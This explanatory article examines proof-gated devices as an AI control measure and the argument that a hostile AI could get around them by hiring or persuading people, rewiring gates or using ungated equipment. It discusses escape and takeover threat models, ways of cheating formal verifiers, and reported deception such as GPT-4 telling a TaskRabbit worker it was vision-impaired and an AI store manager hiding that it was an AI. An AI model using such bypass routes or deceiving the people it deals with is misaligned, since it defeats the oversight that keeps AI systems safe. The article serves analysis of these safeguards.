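# Getting around proof-gated devices: AI systems, human helpers and ungated equipment

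## What is a proof-gated device, and what does its proof cover?

A proof-gated device is a machine that acts on a command only if the command comes with a mathematical proof that carrying it out will not break any of a written set of rules. A small program in the machine checks the proof first. The machine could be a valve, a drone, a DNA synthesizer or a rack of computer chips. The idea comes from AI safety research, where it appeals because the rules ought to hold even when the AI sending the commands is hostile and far cleverer than the people who built the machine. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls this approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). Critics answer that such an AI could bypass the proof check by working through people or other machines.

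### One command, step by step

An imaginary factory has a tank that holds 10,000 litres and a motor-driven valve on the pipe that fills it. An AI system runs the plant, and the owners' one rule is that the tank must never hold more than 9,000 litres. The *specification* is that rule written in a language exact enough for a computer to reason with. The *gate* is the hardware and software between the AI and the valve's motor that checks a command before the device may act on it. The gate also stores three facts about the plant: the open valve lets through at most 300 litres a minute, the level gauge is never off by more than 100 litres, and nothing else feeds the tank.

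The gauge reads 6,000 litres, and the AI asks to open the valve for nine minutes. It attaches a proof, a few lines of arithmetic showing that the level will not exceed 8,800 litres, because the tank holds at most 6,100 now and at most 2,700 more can flow in. The gate passes the proof to its *proof checker*, a small program that confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The proof is valid, so the motor opens the valve. If the AI had asked for ten minutes, the level could have reached 9,100 litres, which is too high. No valid proof exists for that command, so the motor would not turn whatever the AI submitted.

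*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out the same chain for software agents that make payments and bookings, and some of its details matter for valves too. Its gate, the Airlock, writes the statement that needs proving, because an AI that chose the statement itself could pick an easy one. The statement is roughly that, for every state the system might be in given what the AI can see, the rule holds in every state the action could lead to along the way. For the valve, that means every true level from 5,900 to 6,100 litres and every level the tank passes through during the nine minutes.

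A claim about "every state the model allows" is automatically true when the model allows none, so an action that nobody had modelled would pass the check. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore also require a proof that the model covers the action. Because conditions can change while the AI writes its proof, the proof must also hold for a window of later states. Each proof authorises only one action, so the AI cannot reuse Monday's proof on Tuesday, when the tank is fuller.

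### Why nobody has to trust the AI

Nothing in the chain depends on the AI's goals. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agency's agent that tries to book a family into a hotel because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. This hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to prove is false and the booking fails, even though the Airlock cannot detect the conflict of interest.

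The computer scientist George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s. As *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) summarises it, the untrusted author of a program must supply a proof that the program meets the recipient's safety policy. Tegmark and Omohundro applied the idea to physical actions. Their *provable contract* is secure hardware that allows an action only after checking it against a formal specification. They intend it for drones, robots, chemical synthesis and the graphics chips that run AI.

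The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols whose number grows exponentially with their length, whereas checking one means reading it through. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express mainstream mathematics. The checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* cites a checker of 708 lines. Both are short enough for a person to read in full, which matters because a bug in the checker could defeat the whole scheme. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker.

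They gave the approval job to a program because they expected advanced AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge of dangerous equipment. The design takes people out of the approval step, but people in the factory still write the specification, bolt the gate to the pipe and service it.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that no AI could yet verify code automatically at the level they needed. The best system they could cite proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and it also released a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Cook noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). A month later Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification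 feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years. Those proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and a tank and a valve are much easier to verify.

The checker and the specification now need more scrutiny. In 2026 Lean had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let through a proof of something false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions the bug and recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) lists ways an agent rewarded for a passing verdict can cheat, such as weakening the specification until it is trivial or slipping in unproved assumptions. Its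 remedy is to have people review the specification and then block the agent from changing it. This protects the wording, but the paper acknowledges that "A wrong specification can be frozen." For example, the 9,000 litres specified for the tank might be the wrong number.

### The "if" in the guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, places provable contracts in a wider family of methods with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies a proof that the AI's output meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a bound on the risk that it does not. The paper calls this check on the output a "gate". For the tank, the world model consists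 of the flow rate, the gauge error and the assumption that nothing else feeds the tank. Other devices need much more complex world models. One of the paper's examples is a system that must reject DNA sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxins, and its world model has to relate the structure of molecules to disease.

The proof shows that a plan is safe only "relative to the world model", so safety in the real world also depends on how accurate the model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps, then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is 99.9%. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it drops to about 37%, even though the proof is still valid.

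Ciliberto and colleagues spell out their own conditions as four numbered assumptions:

- A1: whatever the checker accepts is true.
- A2: the models include every state that the system can really reach during an action they cover.
- A3: the contract starts in a state that obeys the rules, and the Airlock's own control routine keeps it there between the agent's actions.
- A4: the Airlock runs as specified.

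Given these four assumptions, they prove that the rules hold at every moment until the contract closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. The result is attractive because none of the assumptions is about the agent. But A2 and A4 are claims about real equipment and software, which engineers have to make true and keep true.

Anthropic's proofs about software libraries also apply only under stated conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled environment with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They do not cover larger files or a processor that departs from the model.

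*Containment Verification* (2026) offers a guarantee that does not depend on the AI's goals or training, but it holds only if every effect that the AI has on the outside world goes through the interface that the proof describes. The paper lists this condition among the things that users have to trust, and its machine-checked proofs assume it.

The full guarantee for the tank is that it will never hold more than 9,000 litres if the plant matches its model and everything that fills the tank goes through the gate. If a fitter swaps the valve for a wider one that passes 500 litres a minute and nobody updates the model, the AI's nine-minute proof still checks, but in the worst case the total reaches 10,600 litres, which is more than the tank can hold. If somebody runs a hose in through the hatch, no command reaches the gate, so it has nothing to block. In both cases the tank can overflow even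 though the theorem is still true, because one of its conditions isn't met.

So the proof doesn't establish whether the device stays as its builders made it or whether somebody can get the same result without it. Tegmark and Omohundro recognized the problem of tampering and wanted devices that detect it and erase their own cryptographic keys, but they listed proofs of tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

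### Infinite intelligence, but no hands

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes this kind of guarantee about as far as software allows, so its design is useful for understanding the guarantee's limits. In its example of a self-driving car, a controller sits between the AI and the steering, motors and brakes. The controller runs a "rule enforcement module" that tests every command against rules such as a maximum steering angle for the current speed. If a command fails, the module replaces it with a safe command or with no action.

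In this design, the AI sends no proof. The module decides by itself, and the mathematical proof is about the gate. Ciliberto and colleagues consider such designs limited because they can enforce only rules simple enough for the module to decide on the spot. Asking the AI for a proof avoids that limit. The design is closely related to a proof-gated device, and its guarantee depends on the same condition.

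A security chip checks a digital signature on the module's code before the code loads, and the module checks a signature on its rules before loading them. Either check fails if even one byte has been altered. The signing keys are stored in hardware tokens that never release them. By one estimate, guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years even if each of the world's eight billion people used a 128-core processor.

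The paper assumes a worst-case AI opponent that wants a catastrophe and has "infinite intelligence", defined as complete knowledge of the design and source code, plus the ability to find every vulnerability and compute the best attack, including deception. It then makes three assumptions. Under H1, the AI and the system it controls are on physically separate devices. Under H2, the AI can attack only through software and networks, and hardware attacks are out of scope. Under H3, people can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the critical system from threatening society.

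From there the security proof is short. The signature checks establish that the running module is the one its developers signed and that its loaded rules are the ones the authorities signed. By construction, the module turns any command into one that follows those rules. Assumption H3 is that any command that follows the rules is acceptable, so every command that reaches the brakes or the steering is acceptable, whatever the AI sent. The argument is valid, but it relies heavily on its assumptions. H3 is the only basis for calling the commands acceptable, and without H2 the signature checks would establish much less, because somebody could replace the chip that performs them.

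The experiments are evidence that the module catches mistakes and simple tampering, but only the theorem covers an infinitely intelligent opponent. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plan routes across grid maps, with ten random maps of each size and ten tries at each. Alone, it succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. When the module sent back every illegal move for another attempt, the model succeeded every time. In separate tests, an altered copy of the module would not load, and an unauthorised program could not open the port to the actuators, the parts that move the car.

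The effect of H2 is clearest in the paper's list of nine attack paths. In one, the AI bypasses the module and drives the actuators directly. The paper answers that the operating system lets only the module write to the actuator ports, so the AI would first have to break the operating system, which the security chip prevents. The paper then sets aside physical attacks, such as a robot soldering the actuator's control circuit to the AI's output port. The same exclusion would cover a mechanic who did the soldering. Although the opponent can deceive, none of the nine paths involves tricking a mechanic into rewiring the car or persuading an official to sign a bad rule.

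This is a reasonable scope for a paper on software security, and a controller that closed every software path would be useful, because an AI can try those paths far faster than a person could step in. But the theorem covers only one car, wired in one way. It does not cover the same car after a garage has rewired it, or an older car that never had the controller.

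## How does the bypass argument go, and where can it be denied?

Suppose the AI that runs the imaginary factory is hostile and trying to flood the building. The gate stops it from using the valve, but it has an email account and some money, so it hires a contractor to run a hose in through the hatch.

Critics of proof-gated devices expect a capable AI to find something like the hose in most cases. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

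1. The AI wants some outcome, in the sense that it picks whatever actions it expects to bring the outcome about.
2. A gate blocks one way of getting there.
3. At least one other way exists. It may be a *human route*, in which a person alters the gate, disables it or does the job by hand. Or it may be a *substitute route*, which uses an *ungated device*, meaning one that can do the same physical job and has no such check.
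4. The AI can find one of these ways and afford it.
5. So the gate does not prevent the outcome.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"Does not prevent" can mean that gates on only some devices leave some risk (the weak conclusion) or that such gates are useless (the strong conclusion). If p is the chance of a flood without the gate and q is the chance with it, the weak conclusion is that q is greater than zero, and the strong conclusion is that q is as large as p. If a gate cut the chance from 10% to 4%, only the weak conclusion would be true, and most factory owners would want the gate.

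The four premises support only the weak conclusion. To reach the strong one, a critic has to add that the other way is about as cheap, quick, reliable and hard to notice as the blocked one. The hose fails that test, because opening the valve takes one command and involves nobody else, whereas the hose needs a contractor, who might refuse, turn up on the wrong day or mention the job to the manager. How much this matters depends on how hard the easiest remaining route is. The strong conclusion also ignores accidents, since an AI that has only miscalculated won't look for a contractor when the valve stays shut.

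Tegmark and Omohundro accept the weak conclusion. They quote LockPickingLawyer, who makes lock-picking videos: "Security is only as good as its weakest link". They also write that provable contracts must protect every sensitive device, which would be unnecessary if a few gates were enough.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's main example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. They would put a gate at every stage, including the design software, the chips that run it, the factories that sell the chips, the laboratory's DNA synthesizer and the drones. The synthesizer would require a proof no matter who operated it, so paying the laboratory's staff would not help. This is a good answer as long as the staff use that synthesizer and don't tamper with its gate.

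### If the approver can be bribed, so can the fitter

Both sides expect AI systems to try to manipulate people, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro took people out of the approval step. Their example is the launch of nuclear weapons, where military personnel carry out rules from classified manuals. Omohundro later made the same case against keeping "humans in the loop", a policy the G7 has favoured. He argues that people think too slowly and take in too little information to control very capable systems, and that the job exposes them to coercion. He wants "Humans-Define-the-Loop" instead, in which people write the rules and machines enforce them.

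The main reason for building gates is that an AI might bribe a human approver, such as the officer who approves a launch. An AI that can do this can presumably also bribe the technician who services the gate, so the same concern is a reason to expect that an AI could get around the gate with human help.

This doesn't make the proposal incoherent, because gates could leave an AI with fewer chances to corrupt somebody and a higher risk of exposure each time. An approver rules on every command, and a corrupt approval can look just like an honest one. A technician, by contrast, may visit twice a year, and an altered gate is physical evidence that an inspector could find.

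Tegmark and Omohundro offer little evidence about how easily people can be manipulated. They cite a Medium blog post for their claim that language models can already manipulate people. Either side would need better evidence to rely on this premise.

### Why there is usually another way

The claim that another way exists draws on an idea from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, considers programmers who try to fix an AI's behaviour by adding penalties to its goal. If the AI ranks plan X best and the programmers add a penalty P that covers X, its new best plan may be X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

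The article's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it begins to research a new one. They manage to define a category that covers all forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to do the drugging, which is a substitute route. When they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay people to do it, which is a human route. When they rule that out too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

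In symbols, the AI in round i maximises a utility function Uᵢ, which scores each result, and its best available plan Xᵢ turns out to be bad. The programmers add the penalty Pᵢ to get a new function Uᵢ₊₁. This seems to work until the AI can consider more plans. Its best plan is then Xᵢ₊₁, which is close to Xᵢ but changed just enough to avoid the penalty.

A gate removes some of the AI's options but doesn't change its goal, so the AI switches from its best plan to the best plan the gate doesn't block. The bypass argument is strong when the new plan is nearly as good as the old one, and it weakens as the gap between them grows.

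Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem:

- The AI chooses plans by their consequences, or runs some other search that can hit on a similar plan when the first is blocked.
- The setting is too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans. Noughts and crosses fails this test. If an AI must not play in the centre, a person can go through the other eight squares and confirm that none of them is a near-equivalent of the centre.
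- The programmers have not been able to give the AI an exact definition of what they value. Chess is complicated, but a chess program can have an exact definition of a win, so its programmers don't face an endless series of patches.

The last condition matters much less for gates. The factory's owners can state their rule exactly, as 9,000 litres, but it applies only to commands sent to the valve. A hostile AI would not try to follow it elsewhere.

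Richness matters a great deal, and it varies with the outcome. There are many ways to flood a building, but there may be very few ways to make an advanced computer chip because of *chokepoints*, stages that every route to the outcome must pass through, such as one factory or one essential part. If a chokepoint has a gate, the AI has no substitute and would have to get somebody to interfere with the gate. An AI can also have few options because of how people have connected it to the world. For example, Omohundro says that AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players, pursues a goal but is harmless because it can act only on a Go board.

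Arbital's article recommends letting an AI use only strategies that people have approved, since a list of forbidden ones will always have gaps. A proof gate implements this advice for the valve itself, which stays shut unless a proof arrives. But if the AI has email and a bank account, the gate blocks only one strategy, opening that valve without a proof, and leaves others available.

All this is a thought experiment. As evidence, the article notes that people and companies often respond to a new law by doing the nearest thing that is still legal, but it warns that law-abiding people are a poor analogy for algorithms. The evidence is a good reason to expect another way to exist in a complicated setting, but it does little to show how difficult that way would be.

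### Would the AI be trying?

An AI that isn't trying to bring about the forbidden outcome won't look for a way round the gate. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* gives the usual reason for expecting trouble, which is that power and resources would help a capable AI with whatever it is aiming at, and people are both a possible threat to it and users of resources it could put to other ends. Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources, avoiding being switched off and making copies of themselves.

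*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* raises the possibility that this tendency is weak, or doesn't apply to the goals advanced AI systems will actually have. It cites Drexler's model of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which advanced AI need not be an agent that seeks power, though the paper allows that there may be pressures towards such agents. Paul, a commenter on Arbital's article, similarly thinks that maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions with makeshift penalties "looks totally doomed", so sensible developers will build something else. The article's author replies that Paul's preferred designs would probably end up maximising something too.

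Even if the argument about power is right, it does not fully support the bypass argument. It gives an AI a reason to go after chips, money and electricity, but no particular reason to flood a factory. So it offers a stronger case for expecting a bypass of a gate on computer chips than of a gate on a valve.

A person can also supply the aim. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Chaos-GPT, an altered chatbot that an anonymous hacker gave the goal "Destroy Humanity". It evidently lacked the means to do so.

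It is awkward for supporters of gates to reply that no AI has a hostile aim, since the design appealed because it would hold against a hostile AI. If no AI is hostile, the gate can still catch mistakes, but cheaper safeguards might do that nearly as well.

### Could it find and afford a way round?

To arrange the hose, the AI must know that the hatch exists, find someone willing to help, pay them, and get the job done before anyone notices. An AI connected only to the valve and the gauge can do none of this. Its owners can deny it email and money, keep the building plans off its network, and have someone walk past the tank every hour. Each of these precautions makes the premise less likely to be true of that AI.

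The owners have no such control over other people's AI systems. Omohundro points out that individuals can buy untracked computers and run whatever models they like. Meta reported more than a billion downloads of its open Llama models, which users can modify on consumer hardware. A stranger's AI might have plenty of money and contacts, though it would probably know less about the hatch.

A more ambitious bypass would need less help from outsiders. An AI could set up a hidden site outside all the protected infrastructure, underground or even off the planet, and use robots to start a self-copying factory. In 2024 a critic raised this scenario with Omohundro, who agreed that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the risk to be highest before that was in place. He suggested networks of sensors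 that provably report nothing except specified situations. Rivals might accept such sensors on their territory as part of a treaty against hidden AI, but he said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

The hidden factory would be hard to build. According to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy, so the proposed machine, the Autofac, would have to buy some of what it needs. A commenter on that piece describes a former employer that had tried for more than a decade to fully automate its production. Its machines often ran untouched for six hours or more, but the company still needed people there.

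One essay and one anecdote suggest that a hidden factory would need outside suppliers for some time, and suppliers can notice odd orders. This evidence can't settle the matter, and robots are improving. But the same essay also mentions an active industry of workshops that make custom parts from any design a customer sends, so an AI that needs parts could buy them there.

### Does a missing proof mean there is a way in?

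Tegmark and Omohundro base their bypass argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every model of a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. A model is a mathematical situation in which the axioms hold. So a statement with no proof is false in at least one model. They add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states, and they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and will use it if it is malicious.

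This is correct for a closed machine with a complete description, and it doesn't need Gödel. A controller with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states, and a program can trace every path through them. The program either finds a path to a forbidden state or runs out of paths, in which case the record of its search is a proof of safety.

The practical consequences are weaker than they sound, even for such a machine. With 300 switches there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to write down. Failing to find a proof is therefore not evidence that none exists. A violation can also exist but be infeasible to carry out. The property "nobody without the key can sign a new rule" is strictly false, because anybody could guess the key, but a 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ (2²⁵⁶) possible values, far too many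 to try. The argument establishes the third premise, that a way in exists, but doesn't settle whether an AI could find it and have the resources to use it.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, argues the opposite, that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never performs an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects to press summaries that took this to mean complex AI systems can't be designed without unintended consequences. A result of this kind is about a general test that would give the right answer for every possible program. A gate doesn't need such a test, because it rejects any command that arrives without a valid proof, even though it will sometimes reject a safe one.

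The completeness argument has a more serious problem when the property concerns the world outside the machine. If the axioms describe the valve and the gauge but leave out the hatch, then "the tank never overflows" has no proof, because the axioms allow somebody to put a hose through the hatch. But the hatch in the real factory might be welded shut, in which case nobody could violate the property that way, even though it has no proof. Conversely, if the axioms assume that nothing else feeds the tank, the property has a proof, but a contractor with a hose can still make it false. The completeness theorem links proofs to models of the axioms, and the real factory may not be one of those models.

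Many of the outcomes people worry about most are of this wider kind, such as a piece of DNA harming someone. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates that the biology needed to prove "this DNA will never harm anyone" would take something like a thousand years of progress, noting that about 40 percent of human RNA is still unexplained. AI may shorten that a great deal, but a complete model would also have to cover what people do with the DNA after it leaves the machine.

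Tegmark and Omohundro's reasoning becomes the critics' argument when applied to a whole building or country. Facts about one valve cannot prove that the building will never flood, so by that reasoning a capable AI may find another way to flood it. Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is to extend the proofs to every sensitive device and to society. They define a provably compliant system as hardware, software, a social system or any combination, and they write that all of these can be modelled precisely. For the factory, that would require axioms that nobody has about which contractors will take which jobs. A more modest defender can claim only that this valve will not overfill this tank, and rely on locks and inspections to guard against the hose.

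## Can today's AI systems get people to do physical work for them?

Today's AI systems can get people to do ordinary physical work. They have hired shop assistants and baristas, and one paid a stranger to deliver beer. So an AI with money could probably find a contractor to run the hose into the factory's tank. It's much less clear whether an AI could get a trained technician to knowingly break the rules by altering a gate, because none of the main experiments has tested anything like that.

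An AI could hire someone to do physical work, persuade them to do it by changing what they believe or want, or deceive them into doing something they would refuse to do if they knew the truth. A real attempt might combine all three, but the evidence for each comes from a different kind of study.

### Hiring

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the best-known case, from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and avoid being shut down. During the test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and asked them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

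The test involved one worker and a task on a screen. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for GPT-4. The test showed that a model could invent a cover story when the task required one, but not that it could organise a job by itself.

Three years later, AI systems could hire people for physical work through a website. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026). An AI agent (a program that can plan and act with little supervision) searches the site for people by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message one of them directly or post a job, which the site calls a bounty. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, usually a photo, and the agent accepts it.

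RentAHuman had 130 applicants after the first night and nearly 600,000 by mid-March. The count had passed 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and the company's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now gives more than 787,000 profiles. These are all the company's own figures, and profiles are free to create.

There were far fewer bounties than workers. Becher reports about 11,300 active bounties in March, or about one for every fifty workers, and even that count may be too high. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every publicly visible bounty on 20 February and got 303. The home page showed 12,049 that day, exactly the total number of workers sought across the 303 bounties. The site seems to have counted a single request for 500 people to follow a social media account as 500 bounties.

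Tani told reporters that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March. That figure is hard to reconcile with the public records, which marked only 37 of the 303 bounties as completed and listed no worker as having filled a place in 35 of those. Mehta and Deshkumar's totals are inconsistent, but workers had filled 0.8% of the places on offer by one count and about 2.4% by another. The founders' figure could still be right, because it covers three more weeks and may include jobs that were no longer publicly visible. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

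WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on RentAHuman for two days and earned nothing. Ars Technica carried his account, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), and The Decoder summarises it in *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour. When he applied for jobs, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him.

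### Who was doing the hiring?

Many of the clients on RentAHuman were people. The site gives different identifiers to people using a web browser and to software, so Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each bounty was posted. Of the 303 bounties, 204 came through the browser and 99, about a third, through software. Some of the 99 look automated. The busiest software account posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart, and another posted jobs that required workers to send their results straight to a program. But a person can write a script that posts jobs or tell an agent exactly what to post.

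The site's own labels do little to show which clients are AI systems. In February they described 300 of the 303 clients as human, including every client that had posted through software. The labels had changed somewhat by the end of May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and judged that 779 advertised a real task. Of these, 72 (9%) were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and they used only 20 display names. YeckehZaare warns that the labels can't show who designed or supervised a task, because users or platforms choose them.

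Rogers had a similar impression. He found that founders were closely managing supposedly autonomous agents to promote their own AI companies, as Becher notes. The delivery to Anthropic looks like one of these stunts.

A few cases do look like an AI identifying a need and paying someone to meet it. Semafor describes an agent helping to run a convention that detected beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. Mehta and Deshkumar mention an agent called Clawdia that sought to have an item delivered to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time, though they can't rule out that a person was directing it.

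The work appears to have become more physical. In February, only 14 of the 303 bounties required someone to be at a particular place. In YeckehZaare's sample from May, 378 of the 779 tasks involved some physical action, as did 54 of the 72 tasks with an agent or bot label. Some of the increase may not be real, because the first study used the client's own setting for remote work, while the second had people read each listing. Also, 30 of the 72 labelled tasks were research fieldwork, which suggests that a few clients account for much of the pattern.

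Y Combinator, which invested in the start-up, says on its *RentAHuman* page that the company has since moved into collecting data for AI and robotics firms and has helped with an AI-managed laundromat. Competitors have done worse. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on one rival site and none on another. In August, the first had none and the second had four.

The marketplace was short of clients rather than workers. The typical bounty in February drew 29 applications, and places usually went unfilled because the client never picked anyone. An AI that wants a hose put in a tank needs only one person to agree, so hiring could work even if the marketplace as a whole is a bad business.

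Some people also applied for jobs that were plainly dubious. Mehta and Deshkumar found a bounty for opening email and phone accounts in bulk, which drew 87 applications, and one for help with the one-time codes that protect online accounts, which drew 79. Another client, who wanted somebody to pose as a different person in job interviews, had a related post that drew 72. These numbers are all well above the typical 29. They show that a public advert can attract people who are at least willing to enquire about breaking rules, but not how many would have gone through with it, since applying takes a minute and some applicants may not have understood the job.

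Better screening would catch the crudest requests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging adverts that mention shared passwords, which picked out 52 bounties with one false alarm. They note that a more careful client could reword an advert. The hose is harder to screen for, because the advert would describe an ordinary plumbing job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this is a general problem with hired help, because the AI gains the abilities of anyone it can pay, while responsibility is spread along a chain of people and programs in which each worker may see only a harmless part of the job.

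### AI systems with staff

The clearest evidence that an AI can manage people over months comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and games, with an AI manager called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit (Bernama, 2026). Luna runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

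Luna wrote a job advert, posted it on Indeed and other sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful, according to Good Morning America. Its judgement was erratic. It sometimes offered a job after about three minutes on the phone, and it turned down people with very good CVs. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says Luna also tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan by mistake. Still, it hired two full-time workers and several contractors, including someone to paint a mural.

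Luna didn't tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. This behaviour came up in the ordinary course of filling a job, without a test set up to produce it like the one the Alignment Research Center ran in 2023.

But Luna has a lot of human backing. Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the workers (Fortune, 2026). When Luna decided in August to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). *The AI store manager fired its first human* (The Next Web) adds that somebody first had to remind Luna of its own lateness policy. A hostile AI without a company behind it would have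 to find people to provide a lease and payroll or do without them, though it might need neither for a one-off job like the hose.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an AI called Mona recruited the baristas. In one of its first weeks, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this story and others, including one about a "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's odder purchases. The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days.

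Profit matters little for the bypass argument, since a hostile AI could be willing to lose money. The egg example matters more, because the baristas accepted an AI as their manager but didn't do what it suggested when they could see that it was a bad idea. A technician told to alter a gate is in a similar position, with expert knowledge of the equipment and a better view of it than the AI has.

People can also persuade an AI to make bad decisions. In an earlier project with Anthropic, Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The Next Web reports that a later version did better commercially but was still naive about contracts and impostors. An AI like that would have trouble telling a willing accomplice from an undercover investigator or someone who planned to take the money and leave.

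### Persuading

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive AI with those who hadn't. An AI trained and instructed to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by about 16 points on average.

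A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people in an experiment with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers in an online quiz while a persuader in a chat window pushed them towards a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude or a person who would earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers went along with Claude about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60% of the time. When pushing wrong answers, Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points compared with taking the quiz alone, and the human persuaders lowered it by about 8.

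This is closer to persuading someone to bypass a gate than changing a political opinion is, because the quiz takers lost money if they followed bad advice. But the sums were small, and the quiz takers often didn't know the answer, so it made sense to listen to someone who seemed to. A technician trained never to bypass a gate, by contrast, is sure of the rule. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants who could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't show that Claude would beat a professional con artist.

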